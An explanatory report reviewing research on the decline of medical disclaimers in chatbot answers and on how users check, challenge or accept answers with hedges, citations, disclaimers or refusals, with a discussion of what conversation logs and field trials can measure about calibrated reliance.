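Statements such as "I am not a doctor" have become rare in chatbots' medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, three times each. They ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years in the table refer to the models rather than to when they gave the answers.

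| Year of the models | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average weights all nine models equally, the other eight averaged just over 1%. So most developers' models had almost stopped adding disclaimers by 2024, and Google's followed in 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash added them to 2.1% of answers.

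The team also tested models on medical images and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs, which would put the average for the four models from 2025 at around 10%. Disclaimers on images clearly became less common, but probably not as rare as the reported figure.

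Sharma and colleagues consider the decline a danger to patients and want a disclaimer in every medical answer. It is less clear that the decline has hurt calibrated reliance. "I am not a doctor" applies equally to right and wrong answers, so, like the standing notice under a chat box, it doesn't help users tell them apart. The old disclaimers were also poorly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions, where a wrong dose could do serious harm.

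The researchers did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, although such advice may be more useful because it tells readers what to do. They accessed the models through developer interfaces, so they didn't test what people see in the ChatGPT or Gemini apps. They also didn't measure hedges about the answer itself, which may have become more common. Biswas and Lin compared ChatGPT models and found uncertain wording in 46.7% of answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and in 37.1% of answers from other models.

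### What users typed next

Biswas and Lin studied conversations from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded, and Biswas and Lin used the English ones from the United States up to July 2025. Together, the collections gave 489,283 pairs, each consisting of an answer and the user's next message.

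The researchers used a language model to sort the messages by whether the user checked, challenged or accepted the chatbot's answer. For example, if a chatbot says that applications close on Friday, a user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who asks for help with the application form is accepting. About a quarter of the messages fitted none of these categories, usually because the answer contained no claim to check or the user changed the subject. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 messages, a share the researchers call the "scrutiny" rate.

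The scrutiny rate is approximate. A person who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but only 81% of the "accepting" labels. Since most messages were labeled "accepting", the true rate could be several points higher.

The chatbots often referred to evidence without showing it. They mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some of this gap comes from measurement errors. The software that detected these mentions was right in only about two-thirds of the cases that the reviewer examined, and the records leave out many of the links that users saw. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search engine built around showing its sources, contain a web address. About 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had no source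 attached in the records. This figure is a fairer measure of the problem, but it may also include answers whose links were lost when the conversations were saved.

### Hedges and the replies to them

Biswas and Lin report their main results as relative risk ratios. Each ratio compares the number of replies of one kind per acceptance for answers with and without a certain feature, such as a hedge. Suppose that 1,000 answers without a hedge lead to 710 acceptances, 130 checks and 160 challenges, or about 0.183 checks per acceptance. A ratio of 1.10 for checking means that hedged answers lead to 10% more checks per acceptance, or about 0.201.

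The ratios for uncertain wording were 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. With the invented counts above, 130 checks would become 140 and 160 challenges would become 163, so 1,000 hedged answers would prompt about 13 more questions or objections than 1,000 unhedged ones. This difference is very small, though it is unlikely to be due to chance with so many conversations.

The table shows ratios for several features, adjusted for topic, answer length, model and how far the conversation had gone. The ratios for links are adjusted only for the platform, not the exact model.

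| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (unclear) | 1.08 |
| Reference to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

These results do not show what makes users most careful. A sceptical user may ask for a source, get an answer with a link and remain sceptical, in which case the scepticism led to the link. Chatbots may also hedge more on difficult questions, where users would have doubts anyway. The researchers adjusted for the general topic but had no measure of how hard a question was or whether the answer was right.

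The ratio for uncertain wording may also understate the effect of a clear "I'm not sure". The software looked for phrases such as "may be", which don't always express doubt about the answer, as in "the museum may be crowded at weekends". The reviewer agreed with about 72% of the cases the software flagged. Counting other sentences as hedges would normally make an association look weaker.

The pattern for hedges was different in conversations about technical help. The ratio for checking was 1.08, about the same as elsewhere, but the ratio for challenging was 0.86. Biswas and Lin emphasise that uncertainty favoured checking over challenging in these conversations. The difference comes mainly from a fall in challenges. They estimate that uncertain wording went with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in checking and a fall of 2.9 points in challenging, so users questioned hedged technical answers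 slightly less overall. This may be because people can try out technical advice. If a chatbot says a change will definitely fix a program and it doesn't, the user can object to the claim. If it says the change might help, the user may just report the result and ask for another suggestion.

Refusals were associated with more friction, especially when people were looking for information. In those conversations, challenges rose by 17 points and checks by 3 points. This may discourage developers from making chatbots abstain, even though OpenAI ranks abstaining above answering wrongly. But refusals here include requests declined for any reason, including safety, and users may react more calmly to an honest "I don't know".

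### Who questions the answers?

Scrutiny was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%), where there may be fewer facts to dispute.

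A user who had questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this gap seems to reflect differences between conversations, though finding one problem could also make people more alert. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the gap was close to zero overall and about four points in conversations with at least ten exchanges. Another method of correcting for differences between conversations gave a gap of nearly eight points.

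The features of an answer also predicted the reply poorly. A statistical model that used only those features distinguished the three kinds of reply with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The topic, the purpose of the first message and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

### What the records leave out

More scrutiny does not necessarily mean better reliance, because the study counts a user who challenges a right answer with a wrong correction the same as one who catches an error. It also defines checking as asking the chatbot itself, which hardly helped the people Kim and colleagues watched using ChatGPT. The records don't include clicks on sources or outside searches.

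The method also excludes the last answer in every conversation, because no message follows it. That answer may matter most. A user who is told he doesn't need a visa might start packing, or he might close the chat and call the consulate, and the method would miss both reactions.

Scrutiny rates are hard to compare between chatbots. In WildChat, they ranged from 20.1% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 34.8% for a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024. The later model probably didn't make that many more errors. People may have used it for different tasks or become more willing to argue with chatbots.

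### Measuring calibrated reliance in a live product

A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning some users a chatbot that hedges more and others the usual version. OpenAI already adjusts ChatGPT using what it learns from its users. In January 2026, it reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at two settings after observing that people preferred faster responses, and it says it bases such changes on "ongoing experiments". Its announcement discusses answer quality and speed, but not whether users accepted more of the wrong answers.

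Neither that announcement nor the conversation records measure calibrated reliance. To measure it, a company would have to find out which answers were right and what users did with them. A trial might need about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers for each version, like the test of error words proposed earlier. If 10% of answers were wrong, experts would have to grade about 15,000 per version to find that many. The company would also have to ask users later what they did, since it could not see them book a flight or call a doctor. Researchers can avoid much of this work in a laboratory by planting errors, but it would be hard to justify planting them in a real person's medical advice.

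The field study of gig drivers described earlier shows that researchers can test uncertain wording over several days of real work, but it did not measure calibrated reliance either.

### Why effects may shrink or grow outside the laboratory

People use chatbots for their own goals, whereas in most experiments they answer someone else's questions, often on subjects chosen because few people know the answer. In everyday use, a programmer can run the code and a patient may remember what the doctor said, so an expression of uncertainty could prompt them to check the answer successfully. But someone hurrying to finish an email may ignore one that a paid participant would consider.

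Hedges could also have more or less effect depending on the stakes. A participant loses little by accepting a false statement about South America. People in the survey described earlier cared most about a chatbot's doubts on health questions, so hedges may have more effect when an error would have serious consequences. They may have less effect when the subject is trivial, as it often is in everyday use.

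People probably come to pay less attention to hedges that appear often and are seldom followed by an error, as they may with standing notices. Experience could instead teach them what a particular chatbot's hedges mean, as it did in the trivia experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*. But that takes feedback, which everyday users seldom get. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a week, 10% of the answers are wrong and she discovers one error in ten. After a year she will know of about ten errors, and if the chatbot hedged 40% of its wrong answers, only about four of those will have come with a hedge, which is too few to learn much from. Users get more feedback in tasks such as programming, where errors show up quickly.

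A chatbot may also change before a user has learned how to interpret its expressions of uncertainty. Between February and May 2026, OpenAI announced four updates that altered the tone or style of ChatGPT's Instant models, including one that removed caveats. After such an update, "I think" may appear on different answers than before, and users have no easy way to find out.
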